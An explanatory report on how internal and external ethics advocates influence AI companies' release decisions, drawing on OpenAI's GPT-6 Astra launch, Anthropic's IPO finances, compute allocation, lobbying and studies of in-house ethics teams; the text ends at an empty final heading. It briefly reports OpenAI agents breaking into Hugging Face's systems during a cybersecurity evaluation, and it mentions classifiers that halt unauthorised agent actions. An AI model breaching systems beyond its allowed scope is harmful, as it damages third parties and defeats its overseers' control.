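# How ethics advocates inside and outside AI companies influence release and deployment decisions

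## Who decides on an AI release and who tries to influence it

A release decision is an AI company's choice of whether to make a model or feature available, when, to whom and with what limits. Executives usually make that choice, with advice from safety staff and sometimes from a committee. Other people try to change it on ethical or safety grounds, including employees, people who have quit, outside advisers, testers and campaigners. The term "ethics advocate" covers all of them, whatever their job titles. Advocates are internal if they work for the company making the decision and external otherwise.

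It is hard to tell how much ethics advocates achieve, because companies delay, restrict and cancel AI products for many reasons, including cost, poor performance and fear of lawsuits. An ethical objection often coincides with two or three of these. Judging a case therefore requires knowing something about who had the power to decide, when they had it, and what other pressures they faced.

### Developers and deployers

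The developer builds an AI system and the deployer puts it to use, often as the developer's customer. A developer that launches a chatbot feature, such as ChatGPT's planned adult mode, makes a release decision. A county welfare office that buys software to score families for risk makes a deployment decision. The office did not build the model and probably cannot retrain it, but it chooses whether to sign the contract, which families to score, and whether a caseworker may overrule the score.

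An advocate has to persuade product and research executives in the laboratory's case, and in the county's case procurement officers and elected officials, who answer to voters. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, cites interviews with US public agencies in which Kawakami and colleagues found that pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence on such choices.

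A developer can also be its own deployer, when its staff use a model that the public cannot. This is usually called internal deployment, though companies generally use that phrase more broadly than the EU's AI Act defines "deployer", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that outsiders know much less about these decisions than about public launches. This makes it hard for external advocates to object to internal uses. The paper also cites a suggestion by Stix and colleagues that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

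### One model from proposal to withdrawal

The September 2026 release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented. OpenAI wrote most of the documents, so they are largely the company's account of its own conduct.

Every system starts as a proposal, and the managers who control staff and computing budgets decide whether to pursue it. An objection is easiest to act on at this point, because nobody has built anything yet. But usually only employees know about the proposal, and they may have no forum for objecting to it. Few of the practitioners Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported a formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

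During training, advocates can still influence the data, the requests that the model learns to refuse, the security around the work, and whether the work continues, but company leadership decides. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training afterwards, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI kept one large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. Such a rule would give internal critics a fixed point at which to object, well before launch.

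Testing comes next, although in practice it overlaps with training. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were "critical", the highest level in its safety rules. By 1 September it had concluded that they were, because Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

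OpenAI largely controls which outsiders examine its models before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, says the company "may" seek the views of outside experts. It has often done so. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. An advocate involved at this stage can influence what the testers look for and can produce evidence that people later in the process have to answer.

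The risk review comes next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's announcement of the current version, the group can favour deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. An advocate who convinces the group therefore still needs leadership to accept its recommendation.

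These arrangements change over time and differ between companies. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. At Anthropic, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must give approval in certain special cases, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some companies are vague about who decides, which makes it difficult to lobby the decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its go/no-go rules, partly because its framework did not fully explain who makes the decision.

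Advocates who lose the argument over whether to launch can still win concessions on the terms of access, which the same executives set. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow.

After launch the developer monitors use and can tighten or loosen the limits. OpenAI runs automated classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that they will sometimes halt legitimate work too. This gives paying customers a reason to press for looser limits, in opposition to safety advocates. More people can also raise an alarm at this stage than at any other. OpenAI's governance framework says that reports from employees, users,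 regulators and the press, among others, may start an incident investigation.

The last possible step is withdrawal. The developer or the deployer can withdraw its own service, which works when the model runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people keep their copies, so advocates had to succeed before the launch.

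### Who the advocates are

In-house staff are closest to the work and see plans early, but they rarely control the product. They include engineers, researchers and product managers, some in dedicated ethics or safety teams. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who do ethics work at eight technology companies and found that their main struggle was a lack of authority over product decisions.

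Members of advisory councils come from outside the company and see what it chooses to show them. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg notice, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced security practitioners. External evaluators get more direct access to the models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and time with the researchers, depending on the evaluation.

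Evaluators, including a company's own testing staff, measure a model and report the results. They become advocates when they argue that those results should delay the launch. The distinction matters when assigning credit for a decision, because a test result can stop a release without anyone having campaigned for it.

Campaign groups mostly work without inside access, through the press, regulators, courts and customers. Former employees fall between these groups and current staff. They know how the company made its decisions up to the day they left, but that knowledge becomes outdated.

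"Ethics" here covers two kinds of concern. One is present harms, such as hiring tools that discriminate, chatbots that endanger children, surveillance and lost jobs. The other is catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. People concerned with present harms tend to start from identifiable victims and to use audits, journalism, litigation and labour organising, sometimes to stop anyone from building a given system. Those concerned with catastrophe have to argue about events that have not happened, so they rely on capability tests, thresholds and proposals to pause. Many people care about both, and both groups can want the same outside testing.

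The split affects how advocates can influence a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's governance framework includes a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The harm described in a well-documented complaint of racial bias will ordinarily meet neither threshold. OpenAI does address lesser harms by other means, but an advocate with that complaint cannot count on the process that slowed Astra and has to find another way to influence the decision.

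### What an objection can achieve

The possible outcomes are no change, added safeguards, narrower access, delay, cancellation before launch and withdrawal after it. One case can combine several of these. For example, Astra came out later than it might have, with more safeguards and its most dangerous uses restricted, and OpenAI held back the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The outcomes in that list are not ordered from least to most successful. A permanent safeguard may protect more people than a two-week delay, and a withdrawal can apply to only part of a system. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, kept its algorithm but removed the facial analysis from it. Chappidi and Singh reasonably left such cases out of their count of abandoned systems, but the change would have been a complete win for a campaigner who objected to the facial analysis.

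### Four questions for judging influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what the decision-makers decided and what they would have decided without the advocates. Suppose a campaign group demands a delay and the company postpones its launch by six weeks, but the company's engineers had already found a fault that needed four weeks to fix. The group caused at most two weeks of the delay, even if the company credits it with more.

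Nobody gets to observe the world without the advocates, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. Four questions help:

1. Did the objection come before the decision? If the executives had already settled the matter, the objection did not move them. Fear of criticism can still work before anyone speaks.
2. Did the decision change? To answer this one needs evidence of the earlier plan, such as an announced date, a draft policy or a signed contract.
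3. Did the decision-makers cite the objection? This is useful but weak evidence, since companies can credit critics for good publicity and can also hide the fact that they gave in.
4. Were other causes sufficient? If cost, a failed test or a new law would have produced the same result alone, the advocates changed little, even if the first three answers are yes.

A developer can withdraw a model that critics objected to without citing their objections, as Stanford University did with its language model Alpaca. Critics had faulted Alpaca over misinformation, but as Chappidi and Singh read it, the university's public statement gave the cost of maintenance as the only reason. Cost might well have been enough to end an academic project, though it might also have been a more comfortable reason to give reporters. This evidence doesn't establish whether the critics influenced the decision.

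OpenAI clearly changed its plan for Astra, citing its own evaluations, expert assessments and the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in. Those reasons seem enough to explain the change without any outside campaign. But the evaluations affected the release because OpenAI had a framework, first published in December 2023, that tied test results to safeguards. If some employees or outside critics fought for that rule, they influenced the release nearly three years later, and a search for objections made in August 2026 would miss them.

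### Why the public record misleads

Most known cases came to light because somebody complained publicly, which distorts the sample. Chappidi and Singh offer the best measure of this distortion. They searched a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies, which then held 2,109 entries, and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these decisions, and 77 of the 91 systems had already been deployed.

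They also asked practitioners directly and collected 17 cases. In 12, the organisation had abandoned the system, and in five it went ahead although the practitioner thought it should not have. Ethical concerns featured in three of the 17 cases, and technical trouble during development featured in 14. Many of the abandoned systems ran into problems before deployment.

| | Public database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
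|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

Seventeen cases from volunteers recruited through professional networks cannot establish how often ethics matters in general, but the gap between these cases and those in the database is still too wide to ignore. Part of the gap exists because abandoned prototypes seldom make the news and so seldom reach the database. Another part probably exists because reporters, even in a famous case, hear the accusation of bias without seeing the budget.

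Public cases leave out many of the successes and defeats that happen in private. If an employee talks a team out of a feature in a design meeting, the company has no reason to announce a product that never existed. Defeats can go unreported too. One practitioner in the survey warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent facts, but the client wanted AI anyway and the project continued. The missing successes make internal advocates look weaker than they are, but advocacy in general looks stronger than it is because defeats are also missing. Nobody has counted either kind, so the public cases can't show how often advocates succeed, or even whether a guess would be too high or too low.

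## How advocates compare with developers in money, incentives and access

The best financial figures on any leading AI developer now come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its finances become public mostly through leaks. Google and Meta can pay for AI with revenue from older businesses, so Anthropic's financial position is not typical of every developer.

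### Staff and budgets

Anthropic had just over 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus. Counting the employees who work on safety or ethics is much harder, because an engineer who builds a filter against questions about nerve agents could count as safety staff, product staff or both.

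*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do ethics work inside companies. These people often lack training and steady support from their employers, although their work has become more professional. The studies do not show how many of them there are, because most relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Outside the companies, estimates of the size of the AI safety field depend heavily on whom the author counts, and they usually leave out the trade unionists, journalists and civil rights lawyers who contest AI systems for other reasons.

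Anthropic took in about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $16.29 billion for the first half, and together the two figures match the company's nine-month total of $33.24 billion, within rounding. Anthropic also held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its IPO and an accompanying private share sale raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

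Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Spending by outside groups is also hard to add up, because US charities' annual tax returns appear late and rarely separate AI from a charity's other work. But the gap between the company's money and the charities' is so wide that exact figures hardly matter. Less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue would cover a full year of spending by a charity with a $20 million annual budget.

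Deployers range from county welfare offices to the world's largest corporations. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If a customer of that size refused a model on ethical grounds, Anthropic would have to listen. An advocate with little money may therefore do better to persuade a large deployer than to approach the developer directly.

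### Computing power

Researchers need computing power to run and test models, and safety teams compete for it with teams building new models. Anthropic published a rare measurement of the split in September 2026. Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%.

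Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. It also noted that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Both points are fair, but Anthropic classified the work itself and covered only one week, and the 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

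Outsiders have far less money and computing power than developers. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, published an estimate that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. No charity can match that, but an evaluator can test a frontier model without training one. It does need the developer's permission to run the model, which can matter more to it than money.

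### Time and documents

The developer also sets the timetable, so campaigners who first hear of a model on launch day have no time to assess it before release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model's cyber capabilities might be critical, whereas outside testers had several months with successive versions of GPT-4o. These periods are not really comparable, because testing can start on an early version and developers have no standard way of reporting how long it took. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that new models might develop too quickly to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them.

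Some outsiders now read internal documents. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a survey about use of the model revealed little about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later announced plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access would know far more than a campaign group, and probably more than most employees.

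### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

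For the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) anonymously interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. It drew on an ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

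The wording made the promise hard to enforce. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, but dissolving the team ensured that it would never receive the promised compute. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

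According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which covers all its safety research in one week, while OpenAI's figure covers a single team.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt helped bring him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources also described Sutskever as the only member with enough standing to secure chips for the team. Although OpenAI had given the team a public mandate and a specific pledge, it still depended on his influence over a quarterly budget.

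### What rewards a launch

Staff at AI companies commonly receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain when the company grows. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, as The Indian Express reported. At the offer price, the seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Khaleej Times also expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires.

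When employees hold shares in their company, one who argues for a delay may be arguing against the short-term interests of everyone in the room. But shares also give employees a reason for caution, because a serious accident would lower the price. Once employees can sell their shares, the money makes it easier to resign. Until then, the shares are a reason to stay, especially if the company can take them back. Under OpenAI's former exit terms, departing employees who criticized the company risked losing their shares, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that risk when he left in 2024.

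Promotion decisions can also favour launches. A manager who launches a product can cite it in a performance review, along with its release date and usage figures. An engineer who talks colleagues out of a harmful feature has much less to cite, because the harm never happened.

Outside investors have limited formal power at Anthropic. A single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders would have no voice in how the company is run. But investors can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones. Anthropic may need them to buy because it has signed computing agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. That is more than three times its June cash and flotation proceeds combined.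 An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

Developers also face pressure from rivals. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after OpenAI released Astra, and ten days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so they can switch to a competitor. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

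Internal advocates thus have to answer the argument that a delay only sends customers to a less careful company. That argument holds only if customers would leave and the rival is less careful, and neither is certain. It has not always prevailed at Anthropic, which disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

### What a month's delay might cost

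Suppose that a company the size of Anthropic has finished a model and postpones it by a month. Its older models keep selling, so it does not lose a month's revenue. It loses the extra revenue that the new model would have earned in that month, plus the revenue from customers who move to a rival:

cost = R × (u + s × m)

Here R is monthly revenue, u is the proportion by which the new model would have raised revenue in the missed month, s is the share of revenue that goes to rivals because of the delay, and m is the number of months before that revenue comes back. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives an R of $5.65 billion. The other values are guesses, chosen to illustrate the range.

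| Scenario | u | s | m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wait | 2% | 0% | 0 | $0.11 billion |
| A few leave for six months | 10% | 2% | 6 | $1.24 billion |
| More leave for a year | 20% | 5% | 12 | $4.52 billion |

Growth of 47% in a quarter is about 14% a month. If u is 10%, the new model accounts for most of a typical month's growth. A u of 20% is more than the whole month's growth, so the last row is probably too high unless the model is exceptional.

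The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from whether customers leave and how long they stay away. Lost customers account for three quarters of the cost in the last row. Anthropic mostly charges by use, so customers can leave and return easily. Someone inside the company who wants a delay should probably spend less time on the launch-month figures and more on whether customers would leave.

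In this calculation, each dollar of lost revenue is close to a dollar of lost cash, because much of the computing bill is fixed. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays a release, so the payment is not itself a cost of delay. Selling less would not reduce the payment, though Anthropic could use the idle chips for research.

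The middle estimate is less than 1% of the cash that Anthropic held in June, so the company could afford it. Shareholders might care more about the share price. If news of the delay reduced the company's $1.5 trillion value by 1%, they would lose $15 billion on paper, about twelve times the middle estimate. The founders' share of that loss would be about $1.5 billion. A delay that prevented a serious accident could save far more than it cost, but the company could not record that saving in its accounts.

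The same middle assumptions give about $0.9 billion for OpenAI, based on annualised revenue of $50 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributes that revenue figure to a source who spoke to Reuters in October. Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September, which would raise the estimate to about $1.3 billion.

### Lobbying and the funding of advocacy

Companies also spend money to shape laws that could force them to delay a release. The Verge counted $5.8 million in US federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia from July to September 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The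 Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but readers can check the lower total by adding up the three filings.

Some technology companies spend more than these three. Eleven technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million from Meta, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One that Fortune (2026) reported. Tech Oversight, a campaign group hostile to the industry, says six of the companies also gave more than $190 million for the midterm elections to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit. Lobbying costs the developers little relative to their revenue. Anthropic's $2.11 million equaled about 17 minutes of its revenue for the quarter.

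Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he complained, as Infobae reported, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Companies also lobby for rules that suit them, and the filings list the bills a company discussed but not the position it took. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more careful. She told the Financial Times that the lobbying had been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

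There is no equivalent total for advocates. Those who lobby federal officials may have to report it, but lobbying disclosures do not cover research, lawsuits and talking to reporters, which make up much of advocates' work.

Many advocacy groups depend on grants from foundations and wealthy donors, some of whom own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to work on catastrophic AI risk, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's flotation may create more such ties, because its employees have pledged shares to charity. If some of those shares go to AI safety groups, the groups will have more to spend when Anthropic's share price rises.

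Such a tie does not prove that a group is biased. How much it matters depends on what the group does and whether it could survive without the money. A grant from an Anthropic shareholder is a serious concern for a charity that rates Anthropic's safeguards but a minor one for a charity that studies hiring software. Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see non-public material but still criticised the company's report, so dependence on access does not always prevent criticism.

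### Whether the fear of losing staff gives advocates power

Advocates have skills and credibility that companies need. Safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic named the possible loss of key staff among the risks to its business. Companies cannot produce the credibility they need themselves. A favourable verdict from METR is valuable to them because METR is also willing to publish unfavourable ones.

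Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in late 2026 that public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thinks this is because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear losing staff and recruits who come to see them as villains.

There is some historical support for his view. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they built its closest competitor. OpenAI's executives probably remember this. The revolt of November 2023 also showed that OpenAI's staff could help to overturn a board decision. But they used that power to restore the chief executive, against directors who included the head of the Superalignment team. The threat to leave is strongest when most of the staff support it, and most may not agree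 with the ethics advocates.

Wiblin's own recent cases are mixed. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run and overridden several state AI laws. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, the company had still not offered to let states halt training or deployment. The criticism very probably caused the retreat, since it came first and no other cause is obvious. It is much less clear whether Anthropic was worried about its staff, its reputation or its relations with legislators.

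The other case is evidence against his view. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. They said that the reasons they were given were weak and differed for each person. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without explaining it. Wiblin relays a Wall Street Journal report that the firings grew out of a leak investigation. If OpenAI had been very afraid of alienating its safety staff, it would presumably have been more careful, though it may have feared leaks even more.

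In 2024 staff carried out the threat to leave, which is a harder test of their influence. By August nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The resignations did not save the Superalignment team or get it the promised compute. OpenAI did give way on its exit terms after the news site Vox reported them. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company would change them.

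Rewriting exit paperwork or amending a draft bill costs a company very little, while delaying a release by a month might cost it a billion dollars. Wiblin is probably right that modest pressure can win concessions that cost a company little, but these cases do not show that it can hold back a profitable model. Executives may still drop a plan because they expect resignations, even if no one has threatened to resign.

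The threat may also weaken. Anthropic has multiplied its staff more than sixfold since May 2025, so it evidently has little trouble hiring. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work by August 2026. If AI systems take over more of that work, a company will be able to lose more researchers before it has to change its plans.

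## Ethics and safety teams inside product development

Most people who do ethics work at a technology company cannot stop a launch. They can test a product, write up what they find and ask the product's managers to make changes. Those managers are responsible for revenue and release dates, and they can say no, so an in-house team has to rely mainly on persuasion.

Outsiders know about this persuasion mostly from interviews. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to their 26 participants between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to put generative AI into products. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell software to businesses. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of them specialists in responsible AI, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because they had signed confidentiality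 agreements or because company lawyers advised against it.

### How a team without a veto gets a product changed

An ethics team has to find a product before it can look for harms in it. One of Ahlawat's participants belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and managers but no product, so its members searched the company for products to work on. Ethics workers make friends in product teams, give talks about past scandals and pick up what one researcher called "folk knowledge" about which systems need an audit. Some product teams keep their release dates secret even from colleagues. Once the ethics team has found a system, it may discover that the original developers have left and that nobody documented how the model works. One product team did not give its ethics colleagues access to the version that customers would use, so the ethics workers had to write scripts to scrape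 data from their own company's product.

Next the team needs the support of a product manager, who controls staff time and often the budget for new data. Most of the people Ali's participants approached were friendly. A trust and safety worker, called Dave in the study, would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

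Advice from ethics teams works best while the design is still open, but product teams often ask for it after they have trained the model, when a serious fix would mean missing the launch date. An applied scientist in Ahlawat's study joined a major launch three months before the release date and heard from the outset that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

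A more durable method is to attach the ethics check to an existing review. Product teams expect to pass privacy, security and accessibility reviews before a release, so one more item seems normal. At one company, ethics staff at first had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to complete an optional review, and leadership later made it compulsory. Some teams also add a fairness measure to the software engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so it appears next to the business figures.

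A company can require a review without requiring anyone to act on the results. An engineer whose team had added such a measure said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers have far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement requires little from the product team, whereas a fix competes with its other goals.

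The last step is making the argument, and appeals to regulation work best. According to one participant, a single lawyer who says the law requires something can override any amount of executive disagreement. Ethics workers also appeal to product quality, since customers do not want a chatbot that invents facts or insults them. They briefly gain much more power during a public crisis, and some of what they build during it lasts. For example, one engineer's emergency work on sensitive content during a tense period grew into a broader project.

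An ethics team may get only part of what it wants, even when it makes a good argument. In one case from Ahlawat's study, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team considered that feature a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The ethics team probably changed the release, but not the part that worried it most.

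### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often launch a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers will accept, and improve it later. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" for the narrow range of concerns that in-house teams can get a company to act on. These are mostly problems that create legal risk, make the product worse for many users or could cause a scandal. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it addressed no legal risk in the near or medium term and hurt the product's results.

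Teams justify their work by the number of users it affects, which leaves out harms to small groups. One engineer wanted to promote local civic content, but the team that owned the product doubted that such a small category would improve its main metrics. Another participant had worked on explaining the company's systems to users until the team moved to legal compliance, which left less room for that work.

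The appeal to quality can also lead to a bad solution. A company can avoid offensive output about a minority by blocking every mention of it, which lowers the company's risk but erases the group from the product. The appeal is also of little use to someone who thinks the company should not build the feature. Several of Ali's participants recalled a problem where the right solution was not to use AI.

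Some ethics workers do not see any of this as a compromise. Several of Ahlawat's participants thought product managers should make the final decision, because someone has to weigh fairness against usefulness and cost. This division of labour is sensible if managers do weigh ethics workers' objections, but it is less convincing when the harm falls on people who are not customers, since their complaints will not show up in sales figures. Participants at different companies also said staff had known before launch about some of the faults in generative AI products that later dominated the news, but had not prioritised fixing them.

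### Decoupling

Decoupling occurs when an organisation fails to carry out its stated policy, or carries it out without achieving the policy's purpose. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, and Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school. A head teacher can announce a reform, but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the pupils may learn no more than before.

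Ali and colleagues think AI ethics programs are especially prone to being carried out as promised without achieving their goals, because their results are hard to measure. A company can publish principles, hire a fairness team and give its engineers a testing toolkit, and still release a biased product.

A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers from their personal networks whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. This sample is far too small to generalise from, but a team is unlikely to persuade product managers who have not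 heard of it.

The study identifies three barriers that separate policy from product. The first is the release date, which leaders set partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers resist any recommendation that might delay it.

Metrics are the second barrier. Companies judge staff by a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics rarely has its own. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement, where his job was to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers who try a fairness toolkit often ask what score they need, perhaps 80% or 85%, but there is no clear answer in law or research.

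The third barrier is reorganisation. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations especially harm people who have no formal authority and so rely on personal relationships. After one, Dave may have to work out again who matters in each team.

Under these conditions, people who raise objections take a personal risk. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection if they turned on him. Participants said the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

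Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers do get products changed, but inconsistently, depending on who is on the product team and how skilfully the ethics workers approach them.

### What has changed since the early studies

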